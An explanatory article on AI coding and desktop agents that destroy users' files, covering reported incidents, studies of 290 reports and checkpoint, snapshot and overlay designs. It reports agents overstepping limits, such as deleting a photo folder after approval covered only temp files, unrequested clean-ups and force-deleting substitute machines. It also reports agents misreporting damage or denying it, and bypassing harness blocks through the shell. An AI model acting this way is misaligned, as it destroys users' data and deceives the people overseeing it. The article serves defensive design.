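# Backups and previews before AI agents delete or change files

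## How AI agents lose users' files

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which may open a file, edit it, search a folder or run a command on the user's computer. The agent sometimes takes hundreds of these steps with little help from the person who set the task. Programmers were the first to use agents, but office workers who have never typed a command now use them too. An agent with permission to rearrange a folder may also be able to delete everything in it before anyone watching could step in. Backups and previews are two protections against this. A backup keeps a copy of the files from before the agent touched them, so the user can restore what the agent destroyed. A preview shows the user what the agent is about to do while there is still time to refuse.

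### A folder of photographs

In early February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Anthropic had launched Cowork, an agent for people who do not program, the month before, and offers desktop tidying as one of its sample tasks. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov gave it. It then deleted a folder of all the photographs his wife had taken with her camera in fifteen years, including pictures of children, friends' weddings and travel. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number at more than 15,000.

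Davidov wrote that the agent had tried to rename something and deleted the folder by accident. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's own explanation from a screenshot, which was that its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing photo folder after mistaking it for a separate, empty one. Such explanations deserve some suspicion. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent accidents offline and ran current models on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash did damage in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of them. In Davidov's case, the agent's message at least admits the loss, and its explanation is compatible with what Davidov saw.

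The command `rm` (for "remove") deletes files without sending them to the Trash. When a Mac user drags a file to the Trash, the system moves it to another folder, where it stays intact until someone empties the Trash. `rm` instead removes the file's entry from its folder and frees the space for new data, without keeping a copy. The option `-r` makes the command delete every subfolder as well, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. Files deleted by command on Windows can bypass the Recycle Bin in the same way. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that this happened to a user whose coding agent, Google's Antigravity, was supposed to clear a project's cache but ran its delete command on the whole D: drive.

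The files were not in the other obvious places either. iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, syncs with the computer, so it had already deleted its copies. Recovery software, which searches a disk for data left behind after deletion, found nothing (solid-state drives tend to clear deleted data quickly). Accounts differ on Time Machine, the backup program that comes with every Mac. NDTV reports that it failed, while dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* quotes Davidov as writing that it was not set up on his wife's machine. The second version is probably right, because it comes from Davidov himself.

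A call to Apple's support line saved the photos. Apple keeps files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive, so Davidov could retrieve them from there. When he wrote his post, tens of thousands of files were loading. Nobody had set up Apple's copy with an agent in mind, and it would not have been available if the folder had been outside iCloud Drive or if the family had first missed the pictures in April.

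The story comes entirely from Davidov's posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation and cites a single news report. The workplace-technology site Reworked mentions another Cowork user, who lost 11 gigabytes of files to it while filming a first-impressions video.

### From a request to a deleted file

A language model only produces text, so it relies on the program around it, called the harness, to read or change files. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as the file editor, and its inputs, such as a file name and the line to replace. The harness may ask the user for approval before it carries out the call. It then returns the result to the model and shows it to the user, and the model issues the next call. *Don't Let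 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and takes its title from "YOLO mode", the nickname for a setting in which the agent runs without asking for approval.

Most tools do one narrow thing. When the model calls the harness's file editor, the harness can identify which file is about to change. The shell tool instead passes the operating system a command, a line of text that can start any program on the computer, and the result may be hard to tell from the text. Willison (2025) quotes the command with which Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are folders in a software project, but the tilde in the last is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. An attentive reader who knows the shell would notice this. A command that only starts a script is harder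 to check, because the instructions for deleting files are in the script and don't appear in the command.

A local agent runs under the account of the person who started it, so it deletes and changes files with that person's privileges. Operating systems allow or block a deletion largely based on the account a program runs under, and the file system cannot distinguish an `rm` command run by the agent from one run by the user.

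According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork now runs shell commands in an isolated environment on the company's servers, and the user has to click "Allow" before the agent permanently deletes anything. Isolation protects the rest of the computer, but Anthropic notes that it does not change what the agent can do with the access the user has granted. Anyone who wants the agent to tidy their desktop, for example, has to give it access to the desktop. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), warned that the agent could delete local files and that there was always some chance it would misinterpret an instruction.

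A destructive operation is any action that removes or replaces data, and deletion is only the most visible kind. An agent can also overwrite a file with new contents or truncate it, which leaves an empty file under the same name. If it moves a file onto the name of an existing file, the existing file is lost even though no delete command ran. Batch renaming, another job people give to agents, can easily cause this last kind of loss. If a script names pictures by date and doesn't check for existing names, two pictures taken on the same day get the same name, and only the second is kept.

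Some losses result from two steps that would be harmless on their own. iCloud can remove a file's contents from the computer to save space, leaving an empty placeholder under the same name. In one accident collected by Wang and colleagues, Cowork copied a folder of these placeholders and then deleted the originals, leaving only empty copies. The researchers rebuilt this case and tested OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, both as sold and with approval prompts off. Each product destroyed the files in three out of three runs. Neither did any harm in its 27 runs on nine other rebuilt accidents, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the placeholder mistake when the researchers ran it in their own test harness.

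### Snapshot, checkpoint, backup, staging, preview

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide whether a file comes back.

A snapshot is a record of the state of a set of files at one moment. The version history of an online document, for example, is a series of snapshots. Rollback means returning files to the state recorded in an earlier snapshot. A checkpoint is a snapshot tied to a particular point in the agent's conversation or run, much as a saved game is tied to a point in the story.

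A backup is a copy kept where the event that destroys the original cannot destroy it too, such as on an external drive that is unplugged after each weekly backup. A snapshot on the same disk as the files may be an excellent way to undo a bad edit, but it is not a backup, because the agent might delete it along with the files or the disk might break. In iCloud, the synchronised copy of the photos was not a backup, since the deletion reached it within minutes or hours, but Apple's store of recently removed files served as one for 30 days.

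Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or rejects them. Tracked changes in a word processor work this way, since text an editor cuts is crossed out but stays in the document until the author accepts the cut. A preview shows the user a change before it takes effect, such as a confirmation box for permanently deleting 312 items. It doesn't store a copy of the files, so they are lost if the user approves the deletion because they misread the box or the box was wrong. A snapshot protects the files even if the user wasn't looking.

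### What 290 complaints have in common

A designer cannot tell from single cases which losses to guard against. In what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. GitHub issues, where users publicly report software faults, accounted for 205 of the reports. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports concern thirteen harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

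They then sorted the reports into three groups: 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (demonstrated paths of attack) and 83 weaknesses (flaws that nobody had shown to have an actual effect). The figures on impact cover only the 207 incidents and exploits.

The researchers read 100 reports by hand and used them to write definitions of impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and its labels for the first 100 could be compared with the human ones. The researchers reviewed the output and kept refining the definitions. This procedure is reasonable for a collection of that size, but their description doesn't give the rate at which the agent and humans agreed, so small differences between the shares below should not carry much weight. Each share excludes reports where the answer was unknown.

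| | Share of cases with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote or otherwise wrote to files 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project folder | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | at once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
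| Recovery | easy 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

Harmful writes outnumber deletions, as the first row shows, though the photo case suggests otherwise. Agents replaced source files with stubs, cut files to zero bytes, or put generated data where real data had been. A harness that sent every deleted file to the Trash would not prevent these losses, because an overwritten file is never deleted. The second row covers damage outside the folder the agent is working in, which a protection that watches only that folder would miss. One agent, while installing an add-on, corrupted the user's settings file and then deleted it, along with all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

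Users can't rely on the agent to warn them about damage. In roughly four out of five cases, it either failed to detect the damage or described it falsely. In one case, it reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Most users still noticed quickly. For the 10% who found out later, a backup store with a 30-day limit may not keep files long enough. Most of the 8% who never noticed had passwords or keys leaked silently, in cases that security researchers reported.

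In the examples that Zhong and colleagues give, recovery depended on what the user already had before the accident. Recovery was easy with Git, the program in which most software projects keep their history, because one command fetches the last recorded version. Recovering from backups took more work. Partial losses included work that the programmer had not yet committed to Git, and total losses included personal data without a backup. Backups may not have helped with some of the 40% that nobody could fully recover, because the researchers count leaked credentials among the irreversible effects, and restoring a file does not make an exposed password secret again.

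Zhong and colleagues trace 168 of the 290 reports partly to the model's behaviour. In 130 of them, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to remove a file named "~" and removed the home directory. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 21 it followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page. The counts overlap. The study also traces 218 reports to the harness, mainly to shell commands that get past its safeguards, and 105 to approval requests that users had switched off or could not interpret. Attackers also played a small part in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, who found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. Data loss was the most common harm there too, occurring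 in 32 of the 72 incidents, including the photo deletion.

Nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, so the study cannot show how likely an agent is to destroy a user's file. Nor can it show whether Claude Code has the most reports because it is more dangerous than its rivals or because more of its users write to GitHub. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, acknowledge the same limit in their own catalogue of 487 records. Among the cases in which an agent built on a generative model acted, 24% involved real harm, but that share rises to 40% when they exclude the ten publishers with the most entries, so the figure depends heavily on which websites are included. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has the same problem because it also relies on public issue reports.

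Missing answers also make the percentages uncertain. If, hypothetically, it were unknown whether the files were recovered in half of the 207 cases, 40% of the other half could correspond to anything from 20% to 70% of all cases. People who lost everything are also presumably more likely to post about it than people who restored their files with one Git command.

There is some evidence that most reports of individual incidents are accurate or wrong only in a detail. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reports of agent incidents with the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168, about two thirds, as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unresolved, and two contradicted their sources. One of those two was a widely read story that an agent had erased a finished season of Swedish television, which the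 broadcaster's own investigation attributed to human error. The weakest reports are very unreliable. For example, KOCPC relayed a Reddit post from August 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, asked to make a backup, deleted the user's files. The article describes the loss of a personal folder, but the post it quotes describes the loss of an entire hard drive.

The study's reports end in March 2026, and models have improved since. The best sign that the problem persists comes again from the rebuilt accidents, in which five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. When the researchers removed the hazard, the models made the mistake in at most 1% of runs. With the hazard present, accidents like the photo deletion, in which the agent acts on the wrong target, recurred in 17% to 21% of runs. Because these situations were designed to contain a trap, the rates are also a poor guide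 to ordinary work, but they make it hard to argue that the next model will solve the problem.

Davidov's case could have gone differently at either of two points. He approved the deletion of temporary Office files, but the agent deleted a folder of photographs. Recovering them then depended on a copy he did not know he had. Any mechanism meant to protect files from an agent should therefore be judged on both whether users know what they are approving and whether they can restore the previous state.

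## Checkpoints in coding tools: when they are taken and what they miss

Several coding tools save checkpoints automatically so that a user can restore a project to its state before a request that went badly. There are two common designs. Claude Code copies a file just before its own editing tool changes it. Cline, Kilo Code, Docker Agent, IBM Bob and Tabnine CLI record the whole project in a shadow Git repository, a hidden history separate from the user's own. Both designs can reverse a bad edit. They differ in how they handle files deleted with a shell command, which is apparently how the agent in Davidov's case deleted them.

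### Copying a file before the editing tool changes it

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to rename a function that appears in three files. The harness starts a new checkpoint when the user sends the prompt. Each time the model calls the editing tool on one of the files, the harness saves a copy of the old contents before it writes the new ones. If the user dislikes the result, they type `/rewind`, pick the prompt from a list and choose whether to restore the code, the conversation or both. To restore the code, Claude Code writes the saved contents back and deletes any files it has created since the checkpoint.

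This takes few resources, because the harness copies only what it is about to change. The harness can't determine in advance which files to copy before a shell command runs, so a rewind cannot undo the damage. Anthropic warns users about this, but they can easily miss the warning until they need to undo something. The rewind menu offers to restore code only if the harness recorded an edit after the chosen point. Someone whose agent has just deleted a folder with `rm` may therefore be able to rewind only the conversation.

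Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs on the same harness, describes one exception. A rewind also reverses a shell command's changes to a file if the editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. The harness has a copy of the file, and restoring it overwrites the current contents, whichever program wrote them. A rewind may therefore undo a command's changes to one file but not its changes to a neighbouring file.

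Shell commands are the largest gap, but Anthropic documents several more. The main agent can give part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own instructions. Subagents use the same editing tools, but the session's checkpoints usually don't include their edits. They do include edits made by a forked skill (a packaged set of instructions that runs in its own copy of the conversation) when it runs in the foreground. Forked skills run in the background by default, so few users will have these edits checkpointed unless they change a setting.

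Checkpoints also normally leave out edits that the user makes in another program or that a concurrent Claude Code session makes. If the current session has changed the same file, a rewind can erase those edits along with the agent's work.

Claude Code also skips links when it restores files, and shows a warning with the number skipped. These include symbolic links, which are small files that point to another path, and hard links, which are second names for the same data. This affects ordinary projects, because the package manager pnpm puts hard links in them and some people link their configuration files in from elsewhere. Writing to a link can change a file somewhere else, and before version 2.1.216, a rewind did write and delete through links. Claude Code now also skips a file if its parent folder no longer leads to the same location, or if it cannot safely read the saved copy.

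Finally, the copies expire. Claude Code keeps them for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, one per prompt. When it drops an older checkpoint, it deletes the copies that no remaining checkpoint needs, except the first copy of each file. It deletes all of a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one, unless the user has chosen a longer period. A later rewind can fail with the message "No files were restored". Anthropic tells users to keep their permanent history in Git.

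### Recording the whole project in a hidden repository

Git normally keeps a project's history in a `.git` folder inside the project. The files around that folder are the work tree, which Git compares with the history to find changes. Git also accepts separate paths for the repository and the work tree, so a harness can create a second repository elsewhere on the disk and point it at the user's project. This leaves the user's own `.git` folder unchanged and keeps the agent's checkpoints out of the user's commit history.

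Two commands are enough for a basic snapshot. Here `/store` is the hidden repository and `/project` holds the user's files:

```
git --git-dir=/store --work-tree=/project add --all
git --git-dir=/store --work-tree=/project write-tree
```

The first command finds files that are new or changed since the last snapshot. For each one, it computes a hash, a fixed-length number derived from the file's contents, and saves a compressed copy under that number. With SHA-1, the hash function Git has used from the start, a file containing the word "hello" and a line break has a hash starting with `ce0136`, regardless of its name or owner. Identical files therefore share one stored copy, and an unchanged file doesn't need a new one.

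The second command writes a tree, which lists the names in a folder with the hash of each file's contents. Each subfolder has its own tree, whose hash appears in the list. The top tree's hash is a short string that identifies the state of the whole project, so the harness only has to store that string next to the corresponding message in the conversation.

To restore a file, Git looks up its hash in the tree, unpacks the copy saved under that hash and writes it back to the project. According to Kilo Code's *Checkpoints*, Kilo takes a snapshot before each call to the model and another after the resulting tool calls have run, and it records which files changed in between. When the user clicks "Revert to here" on an earlier message, Kilo first takes a snapshot of the current state so that the user can undo the revert. It then restores the older version of each file changed since that message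 and deletes the files that the agent created. According to IBM's *Checkpoints*, IBM Bob simply resets the shadow repository to the chosen commit and copies all the files from there into the project. Restoring a checkpoint in either tool overwrites unsaved work.

The great advantage over Claude Code's design is that the harness doesn't need to know which program changed a file. Whether the agent deleted a file with `rm`, a Python script or a build tool, the file is in the old tree and missing from the new one. This only works if the tool saved a tree before the deletion, and tools differ in when they save one. Cline commits the state of the project to its shadow repository after every tool call, including shell commands, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. Docker Agent takes snapshots at the start and end of each turn, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. IBM Bob takes one when a task begins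 and one before each file modification, but none before a command. Tabnine CLI takes one only when an editing tool is waiting for the user's approval, so it saves nothing if the user has turned approvals off, according to Tabnine's *Checkpointing*.

Bob and Tabnine may still be able to recover a file deleted by a shell command, because each of their checkpoints covers the whole project. If the agent edits one file at 10:00 and runs `rm` on another at 10:20, the 10:00 checkpoint contains the deleted file, and the user loses only the changes made to it in between. If the agent runs `rm` before making any edits, Bob still has the checkpoint from the start of the task, but Tabnine has none.

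More frequent snapshots help only if the user can restore them. Kilo may take a dozen while it works on a single request, but its interface can return the project only to the point before a user's message. If the agent does an hour of good work in response to one message and then ruins it in the last step, reverting removes the good work too. Cline, by contrast, lets the user restore the state after any tool call.

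All of these tools also leave some files out. A project can contain a file named `.gitignore`, which lists what Git should disregard, typically downloaded libraries, build output and the `.env` file, where programmers keep passwords and settings. Kilo, Docker Agent and Bob apply the same list to their snapshots. That makes sense for libraries, which anyone can download again, but an `.env` file may exist nowhere else. The user's own Git history also lacks the ignored files, so neither it nor the shadow repository can restore them. The shadow repository does save work that the user has not yet committed, and such work accounts for some of the partial losses in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

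Bob also has a built-in exclusion list, which covers images, video, audio, archives, database files and logs. Docker Agent skips newly added files larger than 2 MiB, which would rule out many photographs from a good camera. Git itself does not record empty folders, and the only file permission it keeps is whether the file is executable.

| Tool | What triggers a checkpoint | Changes by shell commands | Files outside the project or ignored by Git | How long checkpoints last |
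|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Each prompt; copies a file before its editing tool changes it | No, except in files the editing tool had already changed | Only those the editing tool changed; links skipped | 100 most recent per session; about 30 days |
| Cline | After every tool call | Yes | Outside: no. Untracked files: yes. Ignored files: not specified | Across editor sessions; no limit given |
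| Kilo Code | Before and after each model call | Yes | Neither | Pruning can remove them after 7 days |
| Docker Agent | Start and end of each turn | Yes, within the working directory | Neither | Until Git's clean-up removes them; no period given |
| IBM Bob | Start of a task and before file modifications | Only if an earlier checkpoint holds the file | Neither | Until the user deletes the task |
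| Tabnine CLI | An editing tool awaits approval | Only if an earlier checkpoint holds the file | Outside: no. Ignored files: not specified | Until the next session starts |

Cline promises that its checkpoints capture everything, "including files not tracked by Git". This clearly covers new source files that the user has not yet added to Git. It is less clear whether it covers ignored files, which the user has told Git to disregard. Anyone relying on checkpoints to protect an ignored `.env` file can delete a test copy and see whether Cline restores it.

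Kilo's seven-day snapshot limit follows from how Git cleans up. Git can delete stored data when no branch or other named reference leads to it. Kilo keeps the hashes of its trees only in the conversation, which Git doesn't check, so the hourly clean-up can remove a snapshot that an open session still refers to. The clean-up runs only while the project's snapshot service is active, so an idle project may keep its snapshots longer.

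A user may also have no checkpoints without realising it. Docker Agent and Tabnine CLI have them off by default. Docker Agent and Kilo don't take them in folders that aren't already Git repositories, which includes almost every folder of personal documents. Tabnine CLI skips them without any message if Git isn't installed. Bob turns them off when one repository is inside another, but notifies the user. Tabnine has stopped developing its CLI and plans to retire it after December 2026.

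### Why the text of a command is a poor trigger

Bob and Tabnine could narrow their gap by taking a checkpoint before any command that looks dangerous. Most of the commands that an agent runs only read files, so this would save a lot of pointless snapshots. The difficulty is in recognising the dangerous ones. Each of these commands can destroy the contents of the same file:

```
rm notes.txt
unlink notes.txt
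find notes.txt -delete
python3 -c "import os; os.remove('notes.txt')"
mv draft.txt notes.txt
sh tidy.sh
```

The first four commands delete the file in different ways. The fifth replaces it by moving another file onto its name, and the sixth runs a script that might contain any of the other five. A rule that checks for `rm` catches only one of them. Adding the next three is easy, but the list is hard to complete because practically every programming language has its own way to delete a file.

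Harnesses already have filters of this kind, which decide whether a command needs the user's approval, but they often fail. Zhong and colleagues traced 52 of their 290 reports to filters that checked the text of a command and missed its effect. They traced 77 to what they call the shell loophole, in which the harness restricts its built-in tools but the agent gets the same result through the shell. In one case, a harness blocked the agent from reading a file, and the agent printed the contents with the command `cat`. One report can count towards both figures. Adding more rules has not solved the problem. Codex has 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code and GitHub's Copilot has 122 in 5,600, and both products appear in the study.

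It is a mistake to trust a command because it is usually harmless. `find` normally just searches for files, but with the `-delete` option it deletes the files it finds. Attackers have used such options to make commands on a harness's approved list write files and run the attackers' code.

Even a command meant only to read data can end up deleting files. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, describes a Codex user on Windows who asked the agent on 4 August 2026 to audit the logs of earlier sessions. One log contained Codex's own safety instructions, including text that works as a delete command. The shell ran that text as a command, and the user lost their entire home directory. A filter that checks for deletions would probably not have flagged a request to read logs.

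False alarms are less of a problem, however, for a checkpoint trigger than for an approval filter. Too many needless approval requests lead people to switch approvals off, while a needless checkpoint only takes a little time and disk space. A harness could therefore keep a short list of commands that are certainly harmless and take a checkpoint before any other command. Cline doesn't need such a list because it takes a checkpoint after every command, and a filesystem that captures every write doesn't depend on the harness to detect commands.

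### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Within a week, three developers had reported that the most capable of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had destroyed their data. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, and his screenshot showed an `rm -rf` command. He acknowledged giving the agent full access to the computer. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost the contents of a production database after the agent ran tests that clear the tables. Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) collected these accounts from the developers' own posts.

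Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, looked into "a handful of reports" and described the most common pattern in a reply on X, quoted in Willison (2026). The user has enabled full access and is running Codex without automatic review of risky actions or the sandbox that restricts which files a command can change. The model then tries to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and deletes the real home directory by mistake.

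`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit from whatever started them, and it normally contains the path of the user's home directory. Many programs keep their settings there. Someone who wants to test a program without touching the user's settings can set `$HOME` to an empty folder, run the test and delete the folder afterwards:

```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run-tests
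rm -rf "$HOME"
```

These lines are safe if they run together in one shell. If a harness starts a new shell for each command, the change made in the first line is lost before the third line runs, and `$HOME` again refers to the user's real home directory. Sottiaux's short explanation doesn't specify whether the override failed this way, but the example shows how small the mistake can be. The mistake is also hard for a filter to catch, because the last line is identical whether it deletes an empty folder or everything in the user's home directory.

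The explanation fits Shumer's loss well but not Lemos's, since clearing a database has nothing to do with `$HOME`. Kudish described a bad path handed to a subagent. Sottiaux claimed only to have found the most common cause, and he called such incidents extremely rare without giving a number of sessions.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour before releasing GPT-5.6. In the system card, its report on its own tests of the model, it warned that GPT-5.6 could be overly persistent and could assume that anything the user had not prohibited was allowed. Ticong describes an internal case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted the workspaces.

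The card also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. According to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, the newer model took "severity level 3" actions more often in simulations of real use. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The card included this warning but little guidance on how users could protect a particular folder.

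Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that in July Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes and further safeguards in the harness. He also promised a full post-mortem. Two second-hand accounts describe what followed in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and that users can no longer end up in full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief digest, lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions and additional training.

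Checking the target is better than checking the text, because it means working out what `$HOME` stands for at that moment. The word "any" in Renascence's version is probably too strong, because Codex would first have to recognise every deletion, including the one inside `tidy.sh`. Neither account mentions a snapshot, so these measures make an accident less likely but don't help a user recover from one.

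Models other than OpenAI's have made this mistake too. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clear out the temporary folders that agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and the script correctly identified the deletion as dangerous. But the test's clean-up step used the same variable name as the test itself, and it deleted the home directory, with 700 GB of data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot had no daily backup and recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other remnants.

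### Which checkpoints would have held the lost files

Codex's default sandbox would have been Shumer's first protection. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains that it lets commands write only inside the project folder, and the deletions that Sottiaux described mostly happened with it switched off. Once the command had run, checkpoints like those in the table would have been of little use. Claude Code's would have covered only the files that its editing tool had changed in that session, perhaps a dozen of all the files on the Mac. A shadow repository would have covered the current project, except for ignored files, but none of his documents or other projects.

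Kilo and Docker Agent keep their shadow repositories in hidden folders under the user's home directory, so a command that deletes the home directory also deletes the snapshots. The user's own Git history can also be deleted, as it was in the accident that TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes. Lemos's tables were in a database, which a checkpoint of project files does not cover. Kudish recovered his files from backups he already had.

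These tools are better suited to deletions inside the project. In one case from Zhong and colleagues' study, an agent deleted all of a project's code. Cline, Kilo or Docker Agent could have restored the code, including uncommitted work, if checkpoints were on and an earlier one held the files. Bob and Tabnine could have restored it as of their last checkpoint. Claude Code could have restored only the files it had edited itself, and the user would have needed Git for the rest. But much of the harm in that study occurred outside the project folder, and none of the five shadow repositories would have had copies of anything there.

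## Snapshots and staging in the filesystem

Programs write to the disk by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel passes these requests to the filesystem, which keeps track of which names belong to which data. Only a few kinds of request, known as system calls, can change a file. `rm`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` all call `unlink` or a close variant of it, and `mv` calls `rename`. The script `tidy.sh` has to use these calls too, whatever it contains, so protection at this level doesn't need a list of dangerous commands.

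The shell replaces `$HOME` with an actual path before any request reaches the filesystem. `rm -rf "$HOME"` then arrives as a long series of requests, each to remove one particular file or folder. The paths show whether these are in a temporary folder or the user's own, but the filesystem can't determine whether the user wanted them deleted. The designs below keep the old data so that someone can reverse the change, mostly without trying to work out what the user wanted. They differ in where they keep the data.

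### Copy-on-write snapshots

A filesystem stores a file as a series of blocks, commonly 4 KB each, and an index that leads to them. Older designs overwrite a block in place. A copy-on-write filesystem writes the new version to free space if anything else still refers to the old block, then updates the index. To take a snapshot, it keeps the current index and copies no file contents, so taking a snapshot of a full disk takes about as long as taking one of an almost empty disk. If a program then changes one block of a 1 GB video, the disk holds the video plus one extra block. If a program deletes the video, the filesystem keeps its blocks reserved as long as the snapshot exists.

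ZFS and Btrfs, which are common on servers and some Linux desktops, can take such snapshots, and so can APFS, the standard format on Macs. Btrfs and APFS can also clone a single file. The clone shares its blocks with the original until either one changes. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that uses clones to give each agent its own version of a project. If the disk can't share blocks, the runtime makes ordinary copies instead.

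Sharing unchanged data between snapshots suits agents because they change little at a time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that one step by an agent repairing software changed about 0.005% of the stored data on average.

However, these snapshots are a poor remedy for the accidents in the study of 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues point out that a folder snapshot covers only folders someone chose beforehand and mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's. If users roll a whole disk back by an hour, they also lose anything they wrote during that hour. A ZFS rollback discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what the agent did. Many Linux machines use a filesystem without snapshots, so their owners would first have to move their data to a new one.

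Mac owners don't need to change filesystems to use snapshots, but a program has to take the snapshot before the accident. It seems that none had done so on the Mac with the deleted photographs.

### Overlays

An overlay leaves the original files alone and collects all changes in a separate folder. Linux has one built in, called OverlayFS. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, its documentation, calls the originals the lower layer and the folder for changes the upper layer. Programs work in a merged view of the two:

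- To read a file, the overlay looks in the upper layer and then, if the file isn't there, in the lower one.
- When a program opens a lower file for writing, the overlay first copies the whole file to the upper layer and sends the writes to the copy.
- When a program deletes a lower file, the overlay puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the original.

A user who lets an agent work only in the merged view can undo everything it did there by deleting the upper layer.

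Renaming can cause a lot of copying. When a lower file is renamed, OverlayFS copies it to the upper layer under its new name, even though its contents haven't changed. Renaming a lower folder fails by default, and `mv` then copies the folder and everything in it. An agent that renamed a folder of 15,000 photographs would duplicate them all. An optional setting prevents this copying for folders but not for single files.

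The upper layer also holds only the combined result of the agent's work. If an agent runs forty commands and the thirtieth does damage, the user can only keep or discard the results of all forty, because the overlay has no record of the state after the twenty-ninth. A harness could freeze the upper layer after every command and put a new one on top, but OverlayFS would then have more layers to search with each command, and it limits how many layers there can be.

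Brown adds that nobody may change the lower files while the overlay is in use, which is awkward on a personal computer. If the user edits the originals while the agent works, the overlay will not crash, but its behaviour is undefined.

AgentFS is an overlay filesystem for agents from the database company Turso. Its upper layer is a single database file, and copying that file makes a snapshot. The user starts a coding agent with a command such as `agentfs run claude`. In a demonstration in Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, Claude Code runs `rm README.md` and reports that the file is gone, while Git, running outside the overlay, shows no change. According to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, the user finishes a session by listing the differences, then either applying the good ones by hand or with a script, or deleting the database file to discard all of the agent's changes.

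AgentFS works on Macs as well as Linux. Its overlay covers only the folder where the user starts it. AgentFS makes most of the rest of the disk read-only, which would stop an agent in a project folder from deleting the home directory around it. In the demonstration, however, the agent can write directly to `.claude`, `.local` and `.npm` in the home directory, where programs keep settings and downloaded packages. Changes there take effect immediately, and deleting the session does not reverse them.

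### How YoloFS stores a change

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, to get renames with little overhead and a separate undo point for every command. It consists of a Linux kernel module and a command-line program. The module sits on top of the computer's existing filesystem, so the user doesn't have to reformat anything. The researchers call the existing filesystem's files the base. Each of the agent's commands runs with the YoloFS view as its root folder, the top of the folder tree, so any path the command uses, inside or outside the project, leads into that view.

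Snapshots and staging in the filesystem cover what the shadow repositories in coding tools leave out, such as ignored `.env` files and the user's documents, as well as Git's own history. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, Git commands are ordinary file operations at this level, so the user can recover even if the agent has wrecked the `.git` folder.

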